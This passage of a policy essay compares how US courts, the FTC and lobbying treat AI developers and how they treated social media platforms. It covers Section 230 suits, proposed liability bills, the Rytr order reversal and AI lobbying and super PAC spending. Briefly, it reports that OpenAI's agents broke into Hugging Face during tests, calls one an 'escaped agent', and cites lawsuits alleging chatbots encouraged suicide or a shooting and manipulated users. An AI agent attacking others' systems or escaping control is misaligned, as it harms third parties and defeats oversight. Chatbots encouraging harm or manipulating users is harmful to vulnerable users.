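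The contrary case starts from the phrase Gorsuch used. Section 230's definitions extend it to software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds like a description of an AI summary. A model's answer also depends on text that other people wrote and on the user's prompt. If a man asks a chatbot to turn his lie about a neighbor into a polished article, he is the source of the lie. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that the statute protects some uses of generative AI on platforms, though it also cites rulings that point the other way.

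These arguments are strong for faithful summaries and for falsehoods that users supply, but weak when a chatbot makes something up. The definition only identifies which services can claim protection, and it doesn't make a service's own statements count as someone else's.

Judges have begun to apply this distinction to platforms that offer AI tools. Bouck v. Meta concerns fraudulent ads that Meta's tools allegedly helped to make. In March 2026, a federal court in California held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its AI had generated the ads' images and text. Katten's *Kattison Avenue* (2026) cautions that the court was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true and that other courts need not follow its ruling.

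### The first AI cases

| Case | Claim | Ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | Defamation | Judgment for OpenAI before trial, May 2025 | Walters recovered nothing |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Defamation | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 | The case moves on to evidence |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (federal court, Florida) | Wrongful death, negligence and product liability | Judge let most claims proceed, May 2025 | Settlement, January 2026 |
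| Raine v. OpenAI (California) | Wrongful death, negligence and product liability | None on the merits | Coordinated with similar cases in San Francisco |

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit, which did not involve Walters. OpenAI won for several reasons. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that ChatGPT's warnings would have stopped a reasonable reader from taking the answer as fact. It also found that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors ruled out negligence. Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the only person who saw the statement knew it was false.

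Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger factual case. He says he first told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot was spreading lies about him. His suit lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false accusations of rape. Google challenged his evidence of damage, publication and fault, but did not include Section 230 among the three grounds in its motion. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, stressing how little a plaintiff has to allege at this stage in Delaware.

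Starbuck says the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, but this is his most doubtful number because he got it from Google's chatbot. Google replied that he can hardly rely on the chatbot for this figure while claiming that it habitually produces false statements.

Lawsuits over deaths have raised different claims. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after using a Character.AI chatbot, argued that the product was dangerous by design. The judge found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care, because the risks of a chatbot that imitates a person were foreseeable. Quinn Emanuel describes most of the early AI cases as depending on ordinary law, with no decision about Section 230, and the Garcia settlement means no higher court will review that case. The Next Web's summary of *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying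 that courts have "rejected Section 230 for chatbots".

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, may get a clearer answer on whether Section 230 protects AI developers. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that his death resulted from "misuse", that its terms barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that Section 230 blocked the claims (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). By June 2026, California had consolidated a dozen ChatGPT cases in one court. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes eight of them. Five of those eight involve deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults.

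OpenAI's other defenses do not depend on Section 230. A woman sued it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

States have found a way to sue that depends less on what a chatbot wrote. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI that share long passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they weren't, so much of each case concerns the company's own statements. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints closely follow the states' earlier claims against Meta, including the accusation that the product manipulates users to keep them engaged.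 Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### Juries against Meta and YouTube

Platforms have been losing some of their protection. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, who blamed addictive features. The same month, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in the state's case over child exploitation. The two awards came to more than $381 million, according to *Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield* (Jones, 2026). The New Mexico award was $375 million.

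The plaintiffs succeeded by basing their claims on the product's features rather than on users' posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who presided in Los Angeles, had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 did not bar such claims. When Meta raised the defense again before the trial, Kuhl (2026) replied that the company was relitigating questions she had already decided. Under her approach, K.G.M. could blame Instagram for features that made it hard to stop watching, but not for hosting a harmful video. In a ruling on expert witnesses, Kuhl wrote that the statute applies only if plaintiffs want "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist" (Mekelburg, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*).

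Meta asked Kuhl in June to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some merit, since people wouldn't keep scrolling without content. But two apps with identical videos can differ in how hard they push a child to watch the next one.

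Higher courts have helped the plaintiffs too. In April the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's attorney general proceed with a similar suit against Meta, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit's August decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) concerned thousands of federal lawsuits over social media and children. The court refused to let Meta immediately appeal rulings that had allowed many claims to proceed, because it read Section 230 as a defense to liability, not immunity from being sued. A company that loses an early argument about the statute must therefore usually litigate the rest of the case before appealing.

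Mike Masnick of Techdirt called this "a huge deal". In his view, the law's real value was in getting bad lawsuits dismissed as early as possible. He is right that cost matters, especially to small websites. They can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case, but they have lost a second chance at dismissal before the expensive part begins.

Section 230 still provides substantial protection. The trial judge in the federal cases called it "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims but let most of them continue. Appeals courts disagree about recommendation algorithms. One allowed claims against TikTok in 2024, reasoning that a personalized feed can be the company's own product. Another protected Meta's algorithms in 2025, and a New York court did the same, warning of practically unlimited liability.

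### Proposals to shield developers or make them pay

Since 2023, lawmakers have proposed changes in both directions.

| Proposal | Effect on liability | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Congress, 2025) | Protects developers when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client | Developers must publish details of the model, and recklessness is not protected |
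| Illinois S.B. 3444 (2026) | Protects frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion in property damage | Developers must publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (Congress, 2023) | Removes any Section 230 defense from claims about a service's generative AI | Creates no new right to sue |
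| AI LEAD Act (Congress, 2025) | Treats AI systems as products and lets victims sue in federal court over defective design or missing warnings | The plaintiff must still prove that the product caused the harm |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, 2026) | Makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Covers actions the developer did not intend |

Some states have already enacted narrower safe harbors, which protect companies that follow set precautions. Texas excuses certain violations of its AI law that a company discovers through its own testing. Utah gives makers of mental-health chatbots a defense against some claims if they write, follow and file a safety policy. California, by contrast, has barred defendants since January 2026 from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

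None of the proposed shields is as generous as Section 230, which protects platforms without requiring them to publish a report or pass a test. Under the RISE Act, an injured patient could also still sue the doctor, who remains responsible for the treatment. The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, is harder to defend. It would shield developers from liability for the largest disasters but not from ordinary lawsuits, and a company could qualify by publishing a report without showing that its precautions worked. Victims of such a disaster might be unable to recover damages from a developer that had been merely careless.

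Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the 2023 bill to ensure that AI companies could not claim a platform's protection, but its wording was broader than that purpose. It covered any claim involving a service's use or provision of generative AI, so a platform that used AI to translate a libelous post might have lost its protection for the whole post. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to it. In March 2026, Carson urged Congress to make the same clarification, because he had learned from Zeran that courts can stretch a plain text.

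The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Richard Durbin, would go further than the 2023 bill by giving victims a claim as well as removing a defense. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause extends beyond what chatbots say to what agents do. It would help victims like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

### The economic arguments

A developer's earnings may be much smaller than the benefits of its product. Suppose an AI tool gives users $100 million in benefits, causes $30 million in harm and earns its developer $20 million. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it will withdraw the tool, even though the benefits exceed the harm. Legal fees add to the developer's costs, even when it wins. Inserra adds that platforms afraid of lawsuits remove lawful material along with the unlawful. He says this happened to discussions of sex after Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018.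 A chatbot developer could similarly stop its model from answering any medical question, including the ones it answers well.

Immunity weakens a company's financial incentive to prevent harm. If a $1 million safeguard would prevent $10 million of harm, society should want the company to buy it, but a company that pays for none of the harm saves money by not buying it. The victims usually can't buy the safeguard themselves.

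Who should be liable therefore depends largely on who can most easily prevent the harm. A doctor who uses AI to read a scan can check the answer against the patient's history, so there is a reasonable case for making the doctor responsible, as the RISE Act would. A suicidal teenager cannot be expected to catch a chatbot's mistakes, whereas the developer chose the training and the safeguards and can see which conversations go wrong. The developer also has a weaker claim than platforms did to the defense that they had not written the billions of posts they carried, because its own model generates the chatbot's replies.

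Lawsuits can still give developers poor incentives. The court in Walters rewarded OpenAI for reducing errors, which is useful, but also for posting warnings, which cost almost nothing. A disaster could also cost more than a developer owns, so the threat of a larger judgment would add little deterrence. Carson's proposed compulsory insurance would help because insurers would have a reason to inspect safety before anything went wrong, but they have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums.

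Supporters and opponents of a liability shield could agree on more than the bills suggest. Carson rejects broad immunity but would allow a safe harbor for developers that pass an independent review. That would give careful developers some certainty without protecting careless ones. It is hard to make such a review demanding enough, and requiring only a published report would not do so.

### How different AI developers now are from platforms

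Section 230 was law before Facebook and YouTube existed, and for most of the platform era it ended many injured people's lawsuits early. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, AI developers had lost several attempts to get cases dismissed early. Jonathan Blavin, a lawyer for the companies in the Ninth Circuit case, and his colleague Andrew Nguyen think courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage in cases over AI (Munger, Tolles & Olson, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026). This difference counts against the claim that Washington is repeating its mistake, because protection from liability was the most distinctive benefit it gave platforms.

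But Washington deserves little credit for the difference, because Congress never voted to keep AI developers exposed to lawsuits. The wording it chose for Section 230 in 1996 happens not to fit AI systems that generate text. When senators tried to confirm this in 2023, a single objection blocked them.

Plaintiffs can sue AI developers but have had little success so far. Walters lost, Garcia settled, and Raine's parents still have to show that ChatGPT's design caused their son's death. Despite their immunity, platforms have so far fared worse before juries than AI developers, with verdicts against Meta and YouTube in 2026. The two industries are also starting to face the same claims, since K.G.M. and the Raines both blame a product's design.

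The remaining gap is widest where a company's own system invents a falsehood or encourages someone to do harm, and narrow where AI only summarizes or promotes what other people have written. Congress could also close the gap without mentioning Section 230 by passing a broad enough statute to preempt the state laws on which nearly all of these suits rest.

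## The Federal Trade Commission then and now

Injured people and state attorneys general have brought most of the lawsuits over chatbots. At the federal level, the FTC is mainly responsible for applying consumer and competition law to AI developers, as it was for platforms. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. It had also let Facebook buy two rivals and later sued to undo both purchases.

### What the agency can do

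Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company can break this rule without saying anything false, for example by storing customers' card numbers carelessly.

The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first violation, so it usually negotiates a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years. If the company breaks the order, it faces fines that now exceed $50,000 per violation. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it harder for the agency to recover victims' money. Some statutes do allow fines for a first violation. Google and YouTube paid $170 million in 2019 under a law on children's data, and since May 2026 the FTC has been able to fine platforms that ignore requests to remove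 sexual images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

Congress has punished the FTC for ambitious rulemaking before. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television ads for sugary food during children's programs. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that The Washington Post accused it of becoming a "great national nanny" and that Congress then cut back its powers.

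Companies must notify the government of large mergers and wait before completing them. The FTC can't forbid a merger itself, but it can sue to block one. In a 2024 dissent about an oil merger, Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, complained that the threat of a suit lets the FTC extract concessions even when its legal theory is weak (Federal Register, 2024). If he is right, the FTC had considerable leverage over Facebook when the company was buying its rivals.

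### Google and Facebook under consent orders

In 2010 Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail and let others see lists of the people its users emailed most. Facebook had made users' friend lists public in late 2009, even for people who had chosen to hide them. The FTC accused both companies of deceiving their users and settled with both in 2011 without a fine. Each had to set up a privacy program and have an outside assessor review it every two years for 20 years, and Facebook also had to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings.

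Google broke its order almost immediately. It told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its tracking cookies, then got around those settings. In August 2012 it agreed to pay $22.5 million, which was about four hours of its revenue and the largest penalty at the time for violating an FTC order.

Facebook went longer without a penalty under its order, partly because the outside assessments were weak. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm Facebook hired, found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users, but the public did not hear the full story until 2018. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors, and this precedent is a reason to doubt that they will catch much.

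The $5 billion fine followed in July 2019. It was about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue for the previous year and far larger than any earlier privacy penalty. The FTC also required a privacy committee on the company's board and made Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners dissented because the settlement did not change Facebook's business model and shielded its executives. Even so, the fine is the best evidence that consent orders can eventually lead to serious penalties, since the FTC could not have demanded so large a penalty without the 2011 settlement.

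### Instagram, WhatsApp and the search inquiry

The FTC was more lenient on competition. In August 2012 it voted 5 to 0 to close its review of Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram. In April 2014 it cleared the $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp, warning Facebook by letter to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises. WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook two years later, and the FTC brought no case over the sharing.

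On January 3, 2013, the FTC closed a long investigation of Google's search business. The previous August, its competition lawyers had recommended suing Google over three practices: copying rivals' content, restricting how advertisers could move their campaign data to other services, and signing exclusive contracts with websites. They did not recommend suing over the most famous complaint, that Google ranked its own services above competitors'. The agency's economists opposed any suit. The commissioners accepted a letter in which Google promised to change the first two practices, and dealt with Google's use of patents in a separate consent order.

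People who cite the lawyers' memo as proof of deference often leave out the economists' conflicting advice. The commissioners had to reject one side's advice or the other's, and losing a weak case would have hurt the agency. But they also settled for voluntary promises on conduct that their lawyers considered illegal, and that was deference by any reasonable definition.

Two later rulings help show the consequences of the delay. In August 2024 a federal judge held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through exclusive deals with phone makers and browser companies. The Justice Department had brought that case in 2020. The contracts differed from those the FTC's lawyers had studied, but the concern about exclusivity was similar. In November 2025 the FTC lost its case against Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had to prove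 Meta currently had a monopoly, and that TikTok and YouTube now competed with Meta for people's time. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The Meta ruling fits both main accounts of the platform era. The FTC sued eight years after the Instagram purchase and found the market transformed, a problem Collingridge would have recognized. Thierer could reply that TikTok had provided the competition the FTC wanted, without a breakup.

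### AI cases since 2023

The FTC began investigating OpenAI within eight months of ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 The Washington Post published the agency's 20-page demand for documents. The demand covered false statements ChatGPT had made about real people and a leak of some subscribers' payment details. The FTC has not brought a public case against OpenAI since then.

In January 2024 the agency opened a study of the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, ordering Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, without buying either company, so the deals did not look like the mergers the FTC usually reviews. A year later, its staff reported that the investors had gained influence over the developers and that the developers had to spend much of the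 money on their investors' computing services. The staff warned that this could make it harder to switch suppliers. The agency did not challenge any of the deals.

The FTC did bring cases against much smaller companies, announcing five on September 25, 2024, under the name Operation AI Comply. "There is no AI exemption from the laws on the books", Lina Khan said, according to The Hill's *FTC targets deceptive AI claims in new crackdown*. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. Another defendant, Ascend Ecom, allegedly took at least $25 million from people who hoped to run online shops with the help of AI, according to PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes*. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) described four of the five cases as routine, since the FTC has been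 suing over get-rich-quick schemes for decades.

Enforcement against such sellers continued after Trump took office. *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024) reports that the agency won permanent bans against Ascend and a similar business in mid-2025. In August 2026 the FTC finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which paid a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

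In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. Such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a particular violation (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

### The Rytr reversal

The fifth AI Comply case concerned Rytr, which sold a writing assistant with 43 tools, one of which drafted customer reviews. A user entered a few words about a product and received a detailed review, often containing information the user had not supplied. According to the Federal Register notice, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. In December 2024 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ban Rytr from selling any service for writing reviews, under an order that was to last 20 years.

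Rytr had not lied to anyone itself, so the FTC accused it of giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. The doctrine dates from a 1922 case about a clothing manufacturer that sold falsely labeled woolens to shops. The Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible for the deception of the shops' customers, even though the shops knew the labels were false. The FTC also charged Rytr with unfairness, arguing that its tool was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* argues that the new step was holding a toolmaker directly liable for what a customer might do.

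Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. Unlike a mislabeled garment, which deceives whoever buys it, Rytr could help an honest customer write a first draft. He would hold the supplier of such a tool liable only if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that a particular customer would use it to deceive. Melissa Holyoak also dissented, stressing that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a single review.

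A year later Ferguson was in charge. Trump had fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and by December the five-member commission had two members, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). On December 22 they voted 2 to 0 to set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies this as the agency's first action under the AI Action Plan's instruction to review old cases.

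In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners reasoned that the original complaint described no violation of Section 5 and that the original order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. The legal reason is respectable, because without a knowledge requirement the FTC could punish the maker of almost any general-purpose tool. Other areas of law set similar limits. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court refused to ban home video recorders merely because some people used them to infringe copyright.

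But the original case was stronger than the comparison with pencils suggests. Nobody writes 10,000 honest reviews, and Rytr's records showed which customers were generating that many. In a better complaint, the FTC might have argued that the company had reason to know what those customers were doing, which would have come close to meeting Ferguson's test. The commissioners conceded that the volume was the closest thing to evidence of knowledge, but said the complaint did not connect it to any deception.

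The second reason is harder to defend. If Rytr broke no law, the order should have been set aside whether or not the company used AI, and if it did break the law, promoting an industry was a poor excuse for setting the order aside. The order also placed little burden on Rytr, which had already withdrawn the feature and could still sell its other 42 tools. Other companies probably benefited most from the decision. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* advised businesses facing FTC orders or investigations over AI to consider whether the same arguments would help them.

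The reversal therefore combines a defensible limit on liability with a clear statement of deference. The agency still opposed fake reviews, and about half an hour after announcing the reversal it said it had sent warning letters about them to 10 companies. Ferguson's rule also wouldn't protect a developer whose own system causes the harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, with no customer misusing them.

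### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

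Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC plans to make executives testify. The request for marketing material suggests a deception case. That would be easier to bring than an unfairness case over an escaped agent, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers to prove unfairness. A company that advertised its safeguards while hiding their failures would be open to a deception claim regardless of what happened to Hugging Face.

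There are some reasons to suspect the agency of selective enforcement. Walker reports that Ferguson had accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Ferguson also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which makes it hard to treat the FTC as independent of the White House. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, and METR sells nothing to consumers. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents than most of their rivals, so an impartial agency might well have started with them.

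In July the FTC also proposed the policy statement that Trump had ordered on state AI laws and warned that companies could face federal enforcement if they altered a model's answers to comply with those laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

### How the two records compare

The FTC investigated AI developers sooner than it did platforms but has not yet finished anything important. Facebook had been open to the general public for about five years when it settled with the agency in 2011. By November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, the agency had not charged OpenAI with anything. That is not slow by platform-era standards, but the OpenAI inquiry, which began in 2023, has already lasted longer than the one that led to the first Facebook order.

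The targets differ more. In the platform era the FTC obtained orders against two of the most powerful companies on the internet. Its completed AI cases have mostly been against small sellers, such as one that offered a fake robot lawyer, and occasionally against large businesses that used AI badly. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition after the FTC accused it of using the technology without reasonable safeguards. Such cases protect some consumers but have little bearing on how OpenAI trains its models.

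The remedies have also been smaller, as one would expect with smaller defendants. But the agency now has a remedy it lacked when it dealt with Buzz. Since 2021 it has made several companies delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. The FTC has never imposed this remedy on a frontier developer, which would fear it much more than a fine because a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

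In both periods the FTC has relied mainly on deception claims, which are easier to prove than unfairness claims. It tried to go beyond deception in the Rytr case, and its reversal of that case makes another attempt unlikely while Ferguson is chair.

The FTC's old orders against Google and Meta still matter for AI. They last into the 2030s or beyond and cover false statements about privacy, so either company could face an immediate fine for lying about what its chatbot does with users' conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic are under no such order. If either told the same lie, the FTC would normally have to start by seeking a promise not to repeat it.

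## Lobbying and election spending

In 2012, while the FTC was deciding whether to sue Google over its search business, Google's spending on federal lobbying rose from just under $10 million to more than $16 million. AI developers have built up their lobbying faster than Google did. Their executives and investors have also put tens of millions of dollars into elections, while the platforms of that period spent only small amounts on them. It is less clear whether either industry got lenient treatment in return.

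### Two generations of lobbyists

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. Google's reports start in 2003, at $80,000. In 2009 it spent $4.03 million, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Weintraub (2010). Its spending jumped in 2012, dipped to about $14 million in 2013, and reached $16.83 million in 2014, narrowly ahead of Comcast, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Spends Record $16.83 Million On 2014 Lobbying* (2015). It spent $16.66 million in 2015 and about $15 million in 2016. Its next peak was more than $21 million in 2018, the year its chief executive first appeared before Congress, according to Fortune's *Google Spent $21 Million Lobbying an Increasingly Tech-Nervous Washington in 2018* (2019). Facebook started lobbying in 2009 and spent $11.6 million in 2017, according to Fortune (2018).

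OpenAI and Anthropic both began reporting lobbying spending in 2023. PowerMap (2026), which compiles lobbying data, lists $260,000 for OpenAI that year and $1.76 million in 2024. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts OpenAI's 2025 total at nearly $3 million. For Anthropic's 2023 spending, PowerMap gives $280,000, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

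The table lines the four companies up by the number of years since each began reporting. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year of lobbying | Google (from 2003) | Facebook (from 2009) | OpenAI (from 2023) | Anthropic (from 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 2 | under 1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | under 1 | 1.4 | nearly 3 | over 3 |
| 4 | under 1 | 3.9 | 2.2 by June | 3.6 by June |
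| 5 | 1.5 | 6.4 | | |
| 6 | 2.8 | 9.3 | | |
| 7 | 4.0 | 9.9 | | |
| 8 | 5.2 | 8.7 | | |

In their third year of lobbying, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about as much as Google did in its sixth. Facebook is a closer match. Anthropic spent nearly as much in six months as Facebook did in its entire fourth year, and OpenAI is slightly ahead of Facebook's pace, though inflation since 2012 accounts for some of the difference.

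Nvidia and Meta don't fit the table because neither is a new company. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, raised its spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025 as it campaigned to sell more of them abroad. Meta, formerly Facebook, raised its spending from $19.2 million in 2023 to more than $26 million within two years. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company.

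That is about as much as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent together. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) puts their combined total for the quarter at nearly $6 million, with each company setting its own record. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counts about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The older platforms therefore remain the biggest lobbyists even though AI is now the main subject. In early 2026, Alphabet and Meta employed 88 and 86 of the 307 lobbyists working for six leading AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).

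### What the reports leave out

A company reports one total for all its federal lobbying. Meta's total covers privacy, digital taxes and online safety as well as AI, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so it doesn't show how much Meta spent on AI. Reports list subjects and often bills, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took. For example, Anthropic reported lobbying in 2025 on the proposed ban on state AI laws, but its filings don't show that it opposed the ban.

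Much influence doesn't appear in the federal lobbying totals, which exclude lobbying of state governments and most advertising and research grants. Trade associations file their own reports, and one for data center developers nearly tripled its quarterly spending during 2025, from $123,000 to $360,000, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. Executives who lobby only occasionally don't have to register. The reports also don't cover political gifts. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft promised money for President Trump's White House ballroom, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC.

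Industry-wide totals have the opposite problem, because they include spending by the industry's opponents. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. But some of that came from groups like the Recording Industry Association of America, which spent more than $1 million that year and wants strong copyright protection against AI companies.

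### Leading the Future, Public First and Meta

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have existed since 2010, but Google and Facebook mostly gave through ordinary political committees, which can give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. The AI groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024 to punish critics and reward friends in both parties (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

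The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, the month after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans are also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The group wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Part of its strategy was to punish lawmakers who pushed state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*).

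Public First wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the critic of Section 230 who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Anthropic has given Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $40 million in two equal gifts, the second in July 2026, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC side. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and issue campaigns, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

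Meta concentrated on the states, where most AI laws come from. It set up the American Technology Excellence Project for state races nationwide and a separate committee for California, and by February 2026 it had reportedly set aside $65 million for state elections. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculate in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that Meta, Google and other technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the money that outside groups raised to influence California's legislative races. Outside groups had spent more than $128 million on those races by late October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. Meta also spent record sums lobbying California officials in 2025, and federal reports don't show its state lobbying or election spending.

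### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act on frontier models and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him. Some of its ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, because that was more likely to bother Democratic voters than a law on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's count. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was more than two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

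Bores finished second in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had once worked for the district's retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Bores's supporters had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, though the result is often taken as a victory for the group. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so if the group's aim was to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, it failed.

The group may have cared more about frightening other legislators. It is hard to tell whether it succeeded, because there is no record of the bills that lawmakers were too nervous to write. The bills that did appear suggest that the effect was small. Illinois enacted an audit requirement stricter than anything in New York's law, and by December members of Congress were proposing powers to block dangerous models. Bores told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

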